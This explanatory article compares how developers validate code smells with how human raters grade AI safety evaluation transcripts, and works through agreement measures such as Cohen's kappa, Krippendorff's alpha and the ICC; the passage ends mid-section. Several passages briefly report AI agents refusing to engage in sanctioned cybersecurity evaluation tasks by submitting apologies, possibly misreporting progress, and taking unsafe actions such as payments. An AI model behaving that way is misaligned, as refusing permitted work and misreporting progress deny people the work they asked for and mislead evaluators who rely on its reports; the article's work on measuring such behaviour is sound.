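# Agreement between human raters in AI safety evaluation, and what studies of code smells show about measuring it

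## What do code reviewers and AI safety raters have in common?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same verdict. It matters in AI safety because a human rater often has to read the record of what an AI system did and label it safe or unsafe. If a second competent rater would have chosen the other label, the number of unsafe cases depends partly on who rated them. Software engineers have studied a similar problem for about two decades. They show developers the same code and ask each of them whether it contains a "code smell", a feature of source code that suggests poor design although the program may run correctly.

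Here is a line from fastjson, an open-source Java library:

```java
void visitMethodInsn(int opcode, String owner, String name, String desc);
```

The line declares a method, a named operation that other parts of the program can call. Each call must supply four values in the right order. One reviewer may object that three of the four are plain text, so a programmer could swap two of them and get no warning. Another may answer that four is not many and that the operation needs them all. In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) asked human raters whether this declaration, along with a near-identical neighbour, was a case of "Long Parameter List". The raters and conventional detection tools judged it smelly, but none of the four language models in the study did.

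In an example from *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an AI agent to download a song on a phone. The agent reaches a page that demands a paid subscription, taps somewhere else and leaves. One rater marks the episode safe because the user has lost no money. A second rater replies that the safe course was to stop and ask the user before paying, and that there is no sign in the record that the agent noticed a payment. Tang, Zhang and colleagues partly agree with the second rater, and put such episodes in a separate category for agents that failed to do anything useful.

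### Code smells and how developers validate them

Kent Beck coined the term "code smell" in the late 1990s, and Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring*, to which Beck contributed, made it popular. *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes Fowler's definition of a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the ...", so a smell does not always mean there is a deeper problem. Contributors to *Code Smell*, a page on an early programmers' wiki, also call a smell only a symptom, and say the programmer still has to look for what needs fixing. *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* (Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that smells cause no errors when the program compiles or runs, so no failing test will settle whether something needs fixing. Smells do harm later, when someone has to understand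 or change the code.

Most research on code smells concerns languages such as Java, in which programmers organise code into classes. A class bundles data with the methods that work on them. A God Class, which some researchers call a Blob, does too much: it controls too many other parts of the program and has too many variables and too much code. A method has Feature Envy if it works more with other classes' data than with its own class's, which suggests that it belongs in a different class. A Long Method is too long or, in the definition that *Crowdsmelling* (2020) uses, carries out more than one function. A Long Parameter List requires the caller to supply too many values.

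None of these definitions contains a number. A detection tool sets a threshold, such as a maximum number of lines or parameters, but a human reviewer has to decide what "too many" means for the code at hand. A reviewer can judge a God Class by reading that class alone, but judging Feature Envy also requires looking at how a method deals with other classes. Alkharabsheh and colleagues note that Fowler himself made exceptions for certain standard designs, including Visitor and Strategy, in which a method deliberately works on another class's data. *Did JHotDraw Respect the Law of Good Style?* (2020), a study of false alarms, gives more reasons to reject a warning: the definition may need interpretation, the developers may have chosen the conflicting design intentionally, or the offending code may be outside their control.

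A tool or a researcher flags a class or method as a suspected code smell, and a developer validates it by reading the code and confirming or rejecting the smell. In *Investigating the Social Representations of the Identification of Code Smells*, de Mello, Uchôa and colleagues use separate words for the two steps: a tool "detects" a smell, and a reviewer "identifies" or discards it. The reviewers' verdicts become reference labels, which researchers treat as correct when they score a tool. Software engineers call a set of these labels an oracle.

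Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic literature review on the code smells datasets and validation mechanisms*, examined 45 datasets and found that 18 had no validation. Most of the hand-checked datasets relied on one expert, and in some cases the experts were the dataset's own authors. The more careful projects used several raters. For one dataset, two master's students classified every candidate separately. The researchers accepted the candidates that both students had confirmed, and the students discussed the rest until they agreed. Settling disagreements this way after independent rating is called adjudication.

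Some studies use graded ratings instead of a yes-or-no question. Souza and colleagues had 76 final-year students score 268 candidates from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell), with at least two students on each, and counted a candidate as smelly if its average was above 3. *An online appendix for the paper "MLCQ"* (Lewowski and Madeyski, 2020) describes a dataset in which 26 developers graded each smell's severity as none, minor, major or critical. For most of the study, the researchers drew classes and functions at random from open-source Java projects instead of using a tool to pick out suspected smells.

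### Safety evaluations and their transcripts

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or whether it does so when it has the chance. Evaluators give the system a task and keep a transcript, the full record of what it said and did. A chatbot's transcript may be a single question and answer. An agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, produces a much longer one. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual contents: the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls, and what the tools return.

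The institute mostly reports pass rates, the share of tasks that an agent solves. But two agents with similar pass rates can differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, one may take more disruptive actions or misreport its progress, and only the transcripts would show it.

In its full case study, the AI Security Institute ran agents built on nine models through 71 cybersecurity exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text by attacking a system or taking a program apart. Each model made ten attempts at each exercise, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Reading 10,000 words takes about forty minutes at an ordinary pace, so one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read the whole set if every transcript were that long.

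Staff read only a sample by hand, from failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They then used a program to count messages and tool calls, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label individual messages in a subset. They were looking for refusals, agents that gave up partway, problems with tool use, and any odd behaviour. They found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by entering an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which would have looked like a lack of skill from the pass rate alone.

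This review examined whether the test results were sound, a narrower question than whether the agents behaved safely, but a code-smell researcher would still recognise its difficulties. By the institute's account, the manual reading needed a tighter protocol, and staff had no settled definition of an "issue". The word could mean anything that affects what evaluators may claim about a model's abilities, or a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to draw out good performance. Two people using these different definitions could read the same transcript and record different issues.

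Raters can be evaluation staff, subject experts or crowd workers, who need no special training and are recruited in large numbers. All of them can work from the same rubric, the written criteria for reaching a verdict. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models on identical instructions, though with texts from political science. For agent transcripts, *ATBench* (2026) used three computer-science graduate students with research backgrounds in agent safety.

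Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that applies the rubric, for most of the grading. Human raters then check the judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), four people working in pairs read 160 complete interactions and labeled whether the agent had respected the stated limits on its authority throughout, for comparison with the judge's labels.

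### The two tasks side by side

| Part | Validating a code smell | Grading a safety transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A class or method, with the surrounding code if the smell calls for it | One action, one reply or a whole transcript |
| Question | Does this code have the smell? | Did the system cross a safety boundary? |
| Categories | Smelly or clean, a five-point scale (Souza and colleagues), or four grades of severity (Lewowski and Madeyski) | Safe or unsafe, sometimes with a third verdict for failing to act (Tang and colleagues) |
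| Rater | Students, professional developers, the researchers themselves | Crowd workers, domain experts, evaluation staff, LLM judges |
| Reference labels | Confirmed candidates, majority votes or average scores | Unanimous or majority verdicts, or verdicts after adjudication |
| Use of the result | Building and scoring detection tools | Scoring the AI system, and checking an LLM judge |

The most useful likeness between code reviewers and safety raters is in the question they answer. In both cases the answer depends on context that the item may not show, even though the question looks simple. If a phone agent sends a message, that is fine if the user asked it to send one and a breach if the user asked only for a draft. As Tang and colleagues explain, the verdict therefore depends on a rule about what the agent may do without asking again. When they relabelled the same actions under a more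 permissive rule, some moved between safe and unsafe. Similarly, a reviewer's verdict on whether a method has Feature Envy can change once the reviewer learns that the programmer was following the Visitor design. A rubric can settle some of these cases in advance. For example, *LPS-Bench* (2026) counts a transcript as unsafe if the agent commits itself to something unsafe and then fails to carry out the task.

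Both fields also have to turn several people's verdicts into one reference label, and the choice of method affects the result. Souza and colleagues average the scores, which turns a split between raters into a definite answer. *LPS-Bench* compared the LLM judge only with verdicts on which both human raters agreed, so the judge was not tested on the transcripts that divided them. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had its raters align on the rubric beforehand, but still reports dropping a few agent actions because more than one label was defensible. Deployed agents will continue to produce such actions, and someone will have to judge them.

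The two fields use their labels differently, which the last row of the table does not show. In research on code smells, the labels mainly serve to build or test a detector. In a safety evaluation, the verdicts are often the finding itself, since the share of transcripts judged unsafe may be the figure that a developer publishes or a regulator reads. Disagreement between raters then directly affects that figure.

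Other differences could limit how much carries over. A transcript can be far longer than a method, and the decisive act may be a single line. Unsafe transcripts may also be very rare. In the moments that Tang and colleagues selected for their risk, the eight agents took the unsafe action between about 8% and 40% of the time. The rate could be far lower in routine use, in which case raters would spend nearly all their time on harmless material. A missed case can also do more harm. An overlooked God Class makes the next change to the program slower and more error-prone, but one wrong tap by a phone agent can approve a payment or expose private information, with no way to undo it.

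Developers and safety raters also make different kinds of judgement. Two developers who disagree about a God Class both want code that people can maintain, and in principle they could wait and see whether the class causes trouble. Raters who disagree about whether a chatbot should have answered a question about self-harm, or whether an agent should have reported its user's fraud, may have different views of what is right, and more information about the transcript may not resolve their disagreement.

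### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Agreement between raters is evidence about reliability. If every rater marks the phone agent safe whenever no money changes hands, their verdicts will match almost perfectly. Those verdicts may be a sound measure of harmless outcomes, but they are a poor measure of whether the agent recognises a risk and responds to it. One agent in the study by Tang and colleagues avoided the unsafe action in about nine moments out of ten, yet chose the safe action in fewer than one in five; the rest of the time it did nothing useful. Raters who agreed that this agent was "safe" because it avoided the unsafe action would have missed how rarely it chose the safe one. Low agreement is a different problem. If two raters give opposite verdicts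 on a transcript and the rubric allows only one correct answer, one of them must be wrong.

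## How is agreement between raters calculated?

Suppose two raters separately read the same 100 transcripts and mark each one safe or unsafe. Their verdicts come out like this:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same verdict. These two raters both label 46 transcripts unsafe and another 46 safe, so their raw agreement is 92/100, or 0.92.

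An agreement of 0.92 is hard to judge because two people who paid no attention to the transcripts would also agree on some of them. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page from the University of York, illustrates this with invented data. Observers A and B each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects, and ten of those subjects are the same. Observer C answers "no" for all 100. A agrees with B on 80% of the subjects and with C on 80% too, although C could have answered without looking at any of them.

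Raw agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two categories but only a third of the time with three, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in their survey of these measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. A study with fewer categories will therefore tend to have higher raw agreement even if its raters are no better.

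### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure for two raters that takes chance into account:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed term is raw agreement, 0.92. The expected term is the agreement the two raters would reach if each used "safe" and "unsafe" as often as before but assigned them without regard to the transcripts. Raters A and B each say "unsafe" half the time, so the probability that both would say "unsafe" about a given transcript is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that both would say "safe" is also 0.25, which makes the expected agreement 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

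The top of the fraction, 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42, is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance. The bottom, 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. So kappa is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. Out of 100 transcripts, chance would produce 50 agreements, and the raters achieved 42 of the 50 additional agreements possible.

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. In the York example, kappa is about 0.37 for observers A and B but 0 for A and C, a difference that raw agreement does not show.

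Chance agreement is only a baseline, and using it doesn't require believing that real raters guess. Its value depends on what one assumes a guessing rater would do. Most of the other measures for safe-or-unsafe verdicts keep Cohen's fraction and change that assumption.

### Other models of chance

The oldest measure of this kind, S, makes the simplest assumption, that a guessing rater picks every category equally often. With two categories, expected agreement is 1/2, so S is also 0.84 for the 100 transcripts. Artstein and Poesio point out the flaw that S can rise when no verdict has changed. For example, adding a third category, "unclear", that neither rater uses lowers expected agreement to 1/3 and raises S to 0.88.

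**Scott's pi** is for two raters and unordered categories. It has the same formula as kappa, but it pools the raters' verdicts before working out chance agreement:

expected = the sum, over all categories, of (the category's share of all verdicts)²

The two raters gave 200 verdicts in total, 100 of them "unsafe", so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and pi is 0.84. Pi and kappa differ when one rater uses a category more than the other does. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. One labels 30 as statements and the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 utterances, so kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341.

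The gap is usually about that small, and pi is never higher than kappa. The two differ mainly in meaning. Kappa compares the raters' agreement with the chance agreement between those same two people, each with their own habits, while pi compares it with the chance agreement between any two raters drawn from a common pool. Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers should choose the measure whose comparison they want to know about. If a safety team plans to give the remaining transcripts to other raters, the common pool seems the more natural baseline.

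**Fleiss' kappa** extends the calculation to three or more raters. Raters can now agree partly, so the observed term becomes the share of agreeing pairs:

agreement on one item = the sum, over all categories, of n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1))

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number who chose the category. If two of three raters mark a transcript unsafe, only one of the three pairs agrees, and the transcript scores 1/3. The observed term is the average over all transcripts, so a value of 0.92 with three raters means they were unanimous on 88 transcripts out of 100 and split on the other 12. Because the expected term comes from the pooled verdicts, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. It requires the same number of verdicts on every item.

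**Krippendorff's alpha** has no such requirement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the 100 transcripts, observed disagreement is 0.08. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 200 will differ. If the first is "unsafe", 100 of the remaining 199 are "safe", so the probability is 100/199, or about 0.503. Alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.503 = 0.841, slightly higher than pi because the first verdict is not put back before the second is drawn. The difference shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

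Alpha handles missing ratings easily because it uses whatever pairs of ratings exist. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only one rating, which cannot form a pair, so the calculation leaves it out and uses the other 40. Alpha therefore suits a team whose raters each read a different part of a large set.

Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ slightly even with two raters, unordered categories and no missing data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of the measures used in language research, states that they are mathematically equivalent in that case. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers label ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, Cohen's kappa is 0.091 and Scott's pi is 0.048. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha moves towards pi as the number of items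 grows. The error in the review would rarely matter in practice, but it could confuse someone trying to reproduce a published figure.

**AC1**, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised, is another measure for unordered categories. It works for two or more raters and keeps Cohen's fraction, but has an unusual expected term:

expected = (1 / (q − 1)) × the sum, over all categories, of share × (1 − share)

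Here q is the number of categories and "share" is again a category's share of the pooled verdicts. For the 100 transcripts, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and AC1 is 0.84. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing language models, explains that expected agreement under AC1 shrinks as one category becomes dominant, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Expected agreement under kappa grows in the same situation.

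All of these measures come to about 0.84 here only because each rater split the transcripts evenly. They can differ widely when unsafe verdicts are rare.

### Negative values

Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than chance predicts. If Rater A marked 50 transcripts unsafe that Rater B marked safe, and marked the other 50 safe when Rater B marked them unsafe, observed agreement would be 0 and kappa would be (0 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = −1. A result near −1 suggests a mistake in the set-up, such as one rater reading a score of 1 as "safest" and the other as "most dangerous".

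However, total disagreement does not always give a kappa of −1. Suppose Rater A marks 90 transcripts unsafe and Rater B marks only the other 10 unsafe. They again disagree on every transcript, but expected agreement is now 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so kappa is −0.18/0.82, or −0.22. The size of a negative kappa therefore means little, and *Measurement in Health and Disease* states that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

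Kappa can be slightly negative even when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the ratings of "summary form" matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category and the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than the observed agreement.

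### Ordered severity scales

In plain kappa every disagreement counts the same. That is reasonable for safe and unsafe, but many rubrics have grades such as none, minor, major and critical. Two raters who say "major" and "critical" are closer than two who say "none" and "critical". Cohen's **weighted kappa**, from 1968, gives each pair of grades a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty / expected average penalty)

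The expected penalty depends on how often each rater uses each grade, as in ordinary kappa. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two grades, so it is 1 for "none" and "minor" and 3 for "none" and "critical". With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that number, so the same disagreements have penalties of 1 and 9.

The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. *Measurement in Health and Disease* has data on 366 patients whose physical health a health visitor and a family doctor each rated as poor, fair, good or excellent. For the same ratings, kappa is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before they see the data and report which ones they used. Cohen suggested that a committee of experts should set the weights, but according to the York page, people probably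 accept their software's default in practice.

Merging grades also changes kappa. For the same patients, merging "poor" with "fair" raises ordinary kappa from 0.13 to 0.19, and also merging "good" with "excellent" raises it to 0.31.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human raters scored an AI agent on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers repeated some questions to check whether each rater gave the same score again. The scores matched exactly 82% of the time on average, and weighted kappa was 0.69. These figures measure raters' agreement with themselves, which is likely to be higher than agreement between different raters, and they are based on only five repeated questions.

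Alpha can also account for the order of the values. The researcher chooses a distance between each pair of values, and alpha weights each disagreement by the square of that distance. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as labels, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers. A published alpha for a severity scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors report the distance they used. AC2 is the counterpart of AC1 for ordered scales.

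### Numerical scores and rankings

Some raters give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose two raters score four transcripts for harm from 0 to 10, and the team counts a score of 5 or more as unsafe:

| Transcript | Rater A's score | Rater B's score | Rater A's verdict | Rater B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

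Rater B always scores transcripts three points lower than Rater A. In effect, B has a higher threshold and calls a transcript unsafe only if A would have scored it 8 or more.

**Kendall's W** measures how similarly raters rank the items. Each rater's scores become ranks, and the ranks for each item are added up:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. The formula needs a correction when ranks are tied. Both raters put the four transcripts in the same order, so the rank totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 5. S is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and W is 240/240 = 1, the highest possible value. But the raters disagree about whether transcripts 2 and 3 are unsafe. Their raw agreement on the verdicts is 0.50, and Cohen's kappa is 0.20.

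W can help a team decide which transcripts to review first, but it doesn't measure whether two raters would report the same number of failures.

W also has no built-in correction for chance. In *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability*, a thesis on how students judge code smells, Mäntylä (2005) explains that random ratings from m raters give an average W of about 1/m, which is 0.5 for two raters and 0.2 for five. As an example of high agreement, Mäntylä calculated a W of 0.888 for five ski-jumping judges scoring 50 jumps at a World Cup event.

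The **intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between items. It has no guessing rater as a baseline. If raters score at random, items do not differ systematically and the ICC is around zero. James lists six versions, and the two most relevant here treat the raters as a random sample from a larger group:

ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

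ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + error variance) / k)

Rater variance is high when some raters are consistently harsher than others. Error variance covers the remaining inconsistency. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a single rater's score, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average score from k raters. Averaging reduces the effect of both kinds of variance, so the formula for ICC(2,k) divides each by k.

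In the example with four transcripts, the estimated item variance is 6.67, the rater variance is 4.5 and the error variance is zero, since the three-point gap never changes. ICC(2,1) is 6.67/11.17 = 0.60, and ICC(2,k) with two raters is 6.67/8.92 = 0.75. Another version, ICC(3,1), measures consistency and ignores constant differences between raters. Like W, it would be 1 here and would not reflect the three-point gap.

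A reader has to check whether a study reports the reliability of a single rater, ICC(2,1), or of the average of several raters, ICC(2,k). If ICC(2,1) is 0.40, ICC(2,k) for five raters is 0.77. If a team reports 0.77 from a pilot with five raters and then has one person grade each remaining transcript, the reliability of those later grades is 0.40.

The **Finn coefficient** is also for scores on a fixed scale, but it compares the raters' disagreement with what uniformly random ratings would produce:

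Finn = 1 − (average variance of the ratings on each item) / ((s² − 1) / 12)

Here s is the number of points on the scale. For a five-point scale the denominator is 24/12 = 2. If two raters are always one point apart, the variance on each item is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.75.

The Finn coefficient can be high when the items are all much alike, whereas the ICC would be low because there is little item variance. *Various Coefficients of Interrater Reliability and Agreement* (Gamer, Lemon and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that calculates both, and Gamer recommends the Finn coefficient when raters differ little. But its baseline is easy to beat. Two raters could each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, leaving the lower scores unused. They would differ half the time, so the average variance would be 0.25 and the Finn coefficient would be 0.875, without either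 having read the items. Unused categories cause the same weakness in S.

### Matching a measure to a rating task

James sorts measures by the type of data, the number of raters and whether ratings are missing. The table below does much the same for tasks a safety team might have.

| Rating task | Measure | Baseline for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters mark every transcript safe or unsafe | Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own verdict frequencies |
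| The same, but the two raters stand for a larger pool | Scott's pi | Pooled verdict frequencies |
| Three or more raters, with equally many verdicts on each transcript | Fleiss' kappa | Pooled verdict frequencies |
| Raters each read only part of the set, on any kind of scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled ratings, drawn without replacement |
| One verdict is much more common than the other | AC1, next to kappa | A term that shrinks as one verdict dominates |
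| Two raters grade severity from none to critical | Weighted kappa | Each rater's own frequencies, with penalties |
| Raters score similar transcripts on a fixed scale | Finn coefficient | Every score equally likely |
| Raters put transcripts in order for review | Kendall's W | None; random ratings give about 1/m |
| One rater will score each transcript | ICC(2,1) | None; based on shares of variance |
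| The team will use the average of k raters' scores | ICC(2,k) | None; based on shares of variance |

### The Landis and Koch bands

To judge whether a kappa is high enough, many researchers use the bands that Landis and Koch (1977) proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The York page prints an adapted version with different wording.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | *Measurement in Health and Disease* |
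|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could consistently describe agreement in one example, a set of multiple sclerosis diagnoses. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patients' records into four classes from "certain" to "doubtful, unlikely, or definitely not". They agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 in New Orleans. Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the first group and 0.30 for the second, both "fair" on this scale. Landis and Koch called the divisions between labels "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on evidence about how much disagreement is acceptable in a diagnosis.

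Later authors have often treated the bands as a pass mark. *LAMUS* (2026), which describes a collection of US court texts labelled with a language model, prints the bands and marks its own kappa of 0.85 as "almost perfect". It concludes that both the guidelines and the model's labels are sound. It also mentions minimums of 0.67 and 0.70 from other work. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, reports recommended minimums from 0.4 to 0.8. It considers the higher minimums more suitable where mistakes could do serious harm and where the definitions are not open to judgement. Rating safety transcripts often involves both a risk of serious harm from mistakes and definitions that are open to judgement, so the advice does not settle which minimum a safety team should use.

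More basically, a fixed band cannot serve as a test because kappa depends on how common each verdict is and on the number of categories, as well as on how well the raters judge. The same raters could fall in different bands on two sets of transcripts. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies. James cites a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare a result with repetitions of the same rating exercise.

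Asking how the disagreement changes the result is more informative. The two raters at the start of this section have a kappa of 0.84, which is "almost perfect". If one "unsafe" verdict is enough to fail a transcript, 54% of the transcripts fail, but if both raters must say "unsafe", only 46% do. Whether this difference of eight percentage points matters depends on the decision the result is used for.

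### Confidence intervals and significance

A kappa from 100 transcripts is an estimate, and another 100 would give a somewhat different value. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this causes. For Cohen's kappa, *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an approximate standard error:

standard error = √( observed × (1 − observed) / (n × (1 − expected)²) )

With 100 transcripts, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / (100 × 0.25)), or about 0.054. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.73 to 0.95, so the true value could be "substantial" or "almost perfect". With 400 transcripts and the same proportions, the interval would be half as wide, from 0.79 to 0.89. The approximation needs more than about five agreements and five disagreements. The 100 transcripts have eight disagreements, so it is just about usable.

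This interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling the transcripts, not from choosing the raters. Two other raters might agree much less.

Many studies report a p-value alongside kappa or instead of it. This is usually the probability of getting a kappa at least as high as the one observed if the true kappa were zero. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the raters agree more than chance predicts, but not that they agree well. Suppose two raters read 10,000 transcripts, each marks half of them unsafe, and they agree on 51.5%. Kappa is 0.03, which is three standard errors above zero, so the p-value is about 0.001. The result is highly significant even though the raters disagree on almost half the transcripts.

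Alkharabsheh and colleagues found something similar when they asked 92 people whether five Java classes had code smells. Among respondents with more than five years' experience, excluding those who knew nothing about smells, Fleiss' kappa for God Class was 0.0437, with a p-value of 0.000375. Five classes are very few, but dozens of respondents form many pairs, so the test could detect even slight agreement. The researchers rightly called this agreement very poor.

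A high p-value is just as easy to misread. For all 92 respondents, the p-value for God Class was 0.0565, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Alkharabsheh and colleagues concluded that there was no agreement. When they excluded respondents without experience of code smells, the p-value fell to 0.0296, and they reported poor agreement, with a kappa of 0.019. A kappa of 0.019 is close to zero whether or not the p-value is below 0.05. James therefore recommends confidence intervals, which show how large the agreement is and how precisely the study measured it.

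## How far do developers agree about code smells?

The clearest early evidence comes from two experiments that Mäntylä ran with students at Helsinki University of Technology in 2003 and 2004. An earlier survey at a company was inconclusive. The twelve developers surveyed gave conflicting ratings, but they worked from memory, and the modules they rated had between 15,000 and 65,000 lines.

Mäntylä wrote a Java program of about 1,000 lines for recording family trees, and deliberately made parts of it worse than necessary for the experiments. Both groups of students judged the same ten methods from it. In 2003, 46 students heard a 20-minute lecture, received written descriptions of three smells and then had exactly five minutes for each method. They rated how strongly the method showed Long Method, Long Parameter List and Feature Envy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They also said, on a five-point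 scale from "no" to "yes, immediately", whether they would refactor it, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. Mäntylä had excluded five other students who clearly had not followed the instructions, and whose answers included reports of a somewhat long parameter list in a method with no parameters.

In 2004, a different group of 36 students answered only the refactoring question, in a web survey. Mäntylä gave them no descriptions of smells and asked them to explain each answer in writing.

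He measured agreement with Kendall's W. The table also includes his figure for ski-jumping judges. Its last column shows the average correlation between two raters' rankings.

| Question | Raters | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski jumps, World Cup event | 5 | 0.888 | 0.86 |
| Long Parameter List, 2003 | 46 | 0.816 | 0.81 |
| Long Method, 2003 | 46 | 0.777 | 0.77 |
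| Would you refactor? 2004 | 36 | 0.397 | 0.38 |
| Would you refactor? 2003 | 45 | 0.353 | 0.34 |
| Feature Envy, 2003 | 44 | 0.238 | 0.22 |

The last column adjusts W for the number of raters, m, using the formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1). Without this adjustment, the ski judges would have an advantage, because random rankings give a higher W with five raters than with 46. After the adjustment, the students still ranked parameter lists almost as consistently as professional judges rank ski jumps.

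Mäntylä expected high agreement on every question but found low agreement on Feature Envy and refactoring. All five of his results were statistically significant, including the low ones. Three of the 46 participants volunteered afterwards that they had not fully understood Feature Envy, and others may have had the same trouble without saying so, so a poor explanation could account for part of the low agreement. This is less likely for the refactoring results, because students are unlikely to have misunderstood that question and agreement was about equally low in both years, whether or not they had descriptions of smells to refer to.

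### Counting and interpreting

Mäntylä also used regression to estimate how much of the variation in the ratings he could predict from six measurements of the code, such as its number of lines, parameters and calls to other classes. The measurements explained 71% of the variation for Long Method and 76% for Long Parameter List, but only 10% for Feature Envy. They explained 32% of the variation in the refactoring decision in 2003 and 26% in 2004. The students' backgrounds, including their work experience, explained less than 9% on every question.

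So agreement was high when students could count something, such as parameters, and low when they had to interpret the code. To judge Feature Envy, for example, a reviewer has to decide what each class is for, and two reasonable people may divide up the same program differently.

The result for Long Method is surprising because the handout described the smell as methods that are hard to understand, hard to reuse and try to do several things at once, and did not define it by length. Those qualities are open to interpretation, yet the number of lines was by far the best predictor of the ratings. The students seem to have shared length as a shortcut. This is reasonable, since long methods often do too much, but they could all miss a short method that does two unrelated jobs.

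As Mäntylä points out, the regressions are not independent support for the pattern. A method has the same number of lines for every rater, so where raters disagree, no measurement of the code can predict all their answers. The 10% for Feature Envy is therefore partly a result of the low W. The high percentages are more informative because they show what the students were agreeing about.

The students mostly based their refactoring decisions on the smells they saw, but they didn't all see the same smells. Their smell ratings explained 62% of the variation in those decisions, although the form encouraged this link by asking about smells first and then about refactoring "to remove the smells".

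### From rankings to verdicts

Kendall's W ignores thresholds, so Mäntylä's high figures show only that people agree on the order of the ten methods, which had zero to six parameters and 9 to 84 lines. The students might still have disagreed about which methods were smelly.

In the doctoral thesis *Histrategy*, Mário Hozano Lucas de Souza (2017) lists what a reviewer has to settle before calling even a Long Method a smell. The reviewer must decide whether to judge by the number of lines and, if so, how many are too many and whether blank lines and comments count. They must also decide whether a long method is acceptable when the technology it relies on requires it.

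Souza measured how far 75 developers agreed on yes-or-no verdicts for 15 smells. For each smell, six developers from universities and six from industry judged the same 15 pieces of code, giving 180 verdicts per smell and about 2,700 in all. They read a description of the smell based on Fowler's but saw no example, because an example might have steered them. Souza calculated Fleiss' kappa for each smell and counted anything above 0.40 as good agreement.

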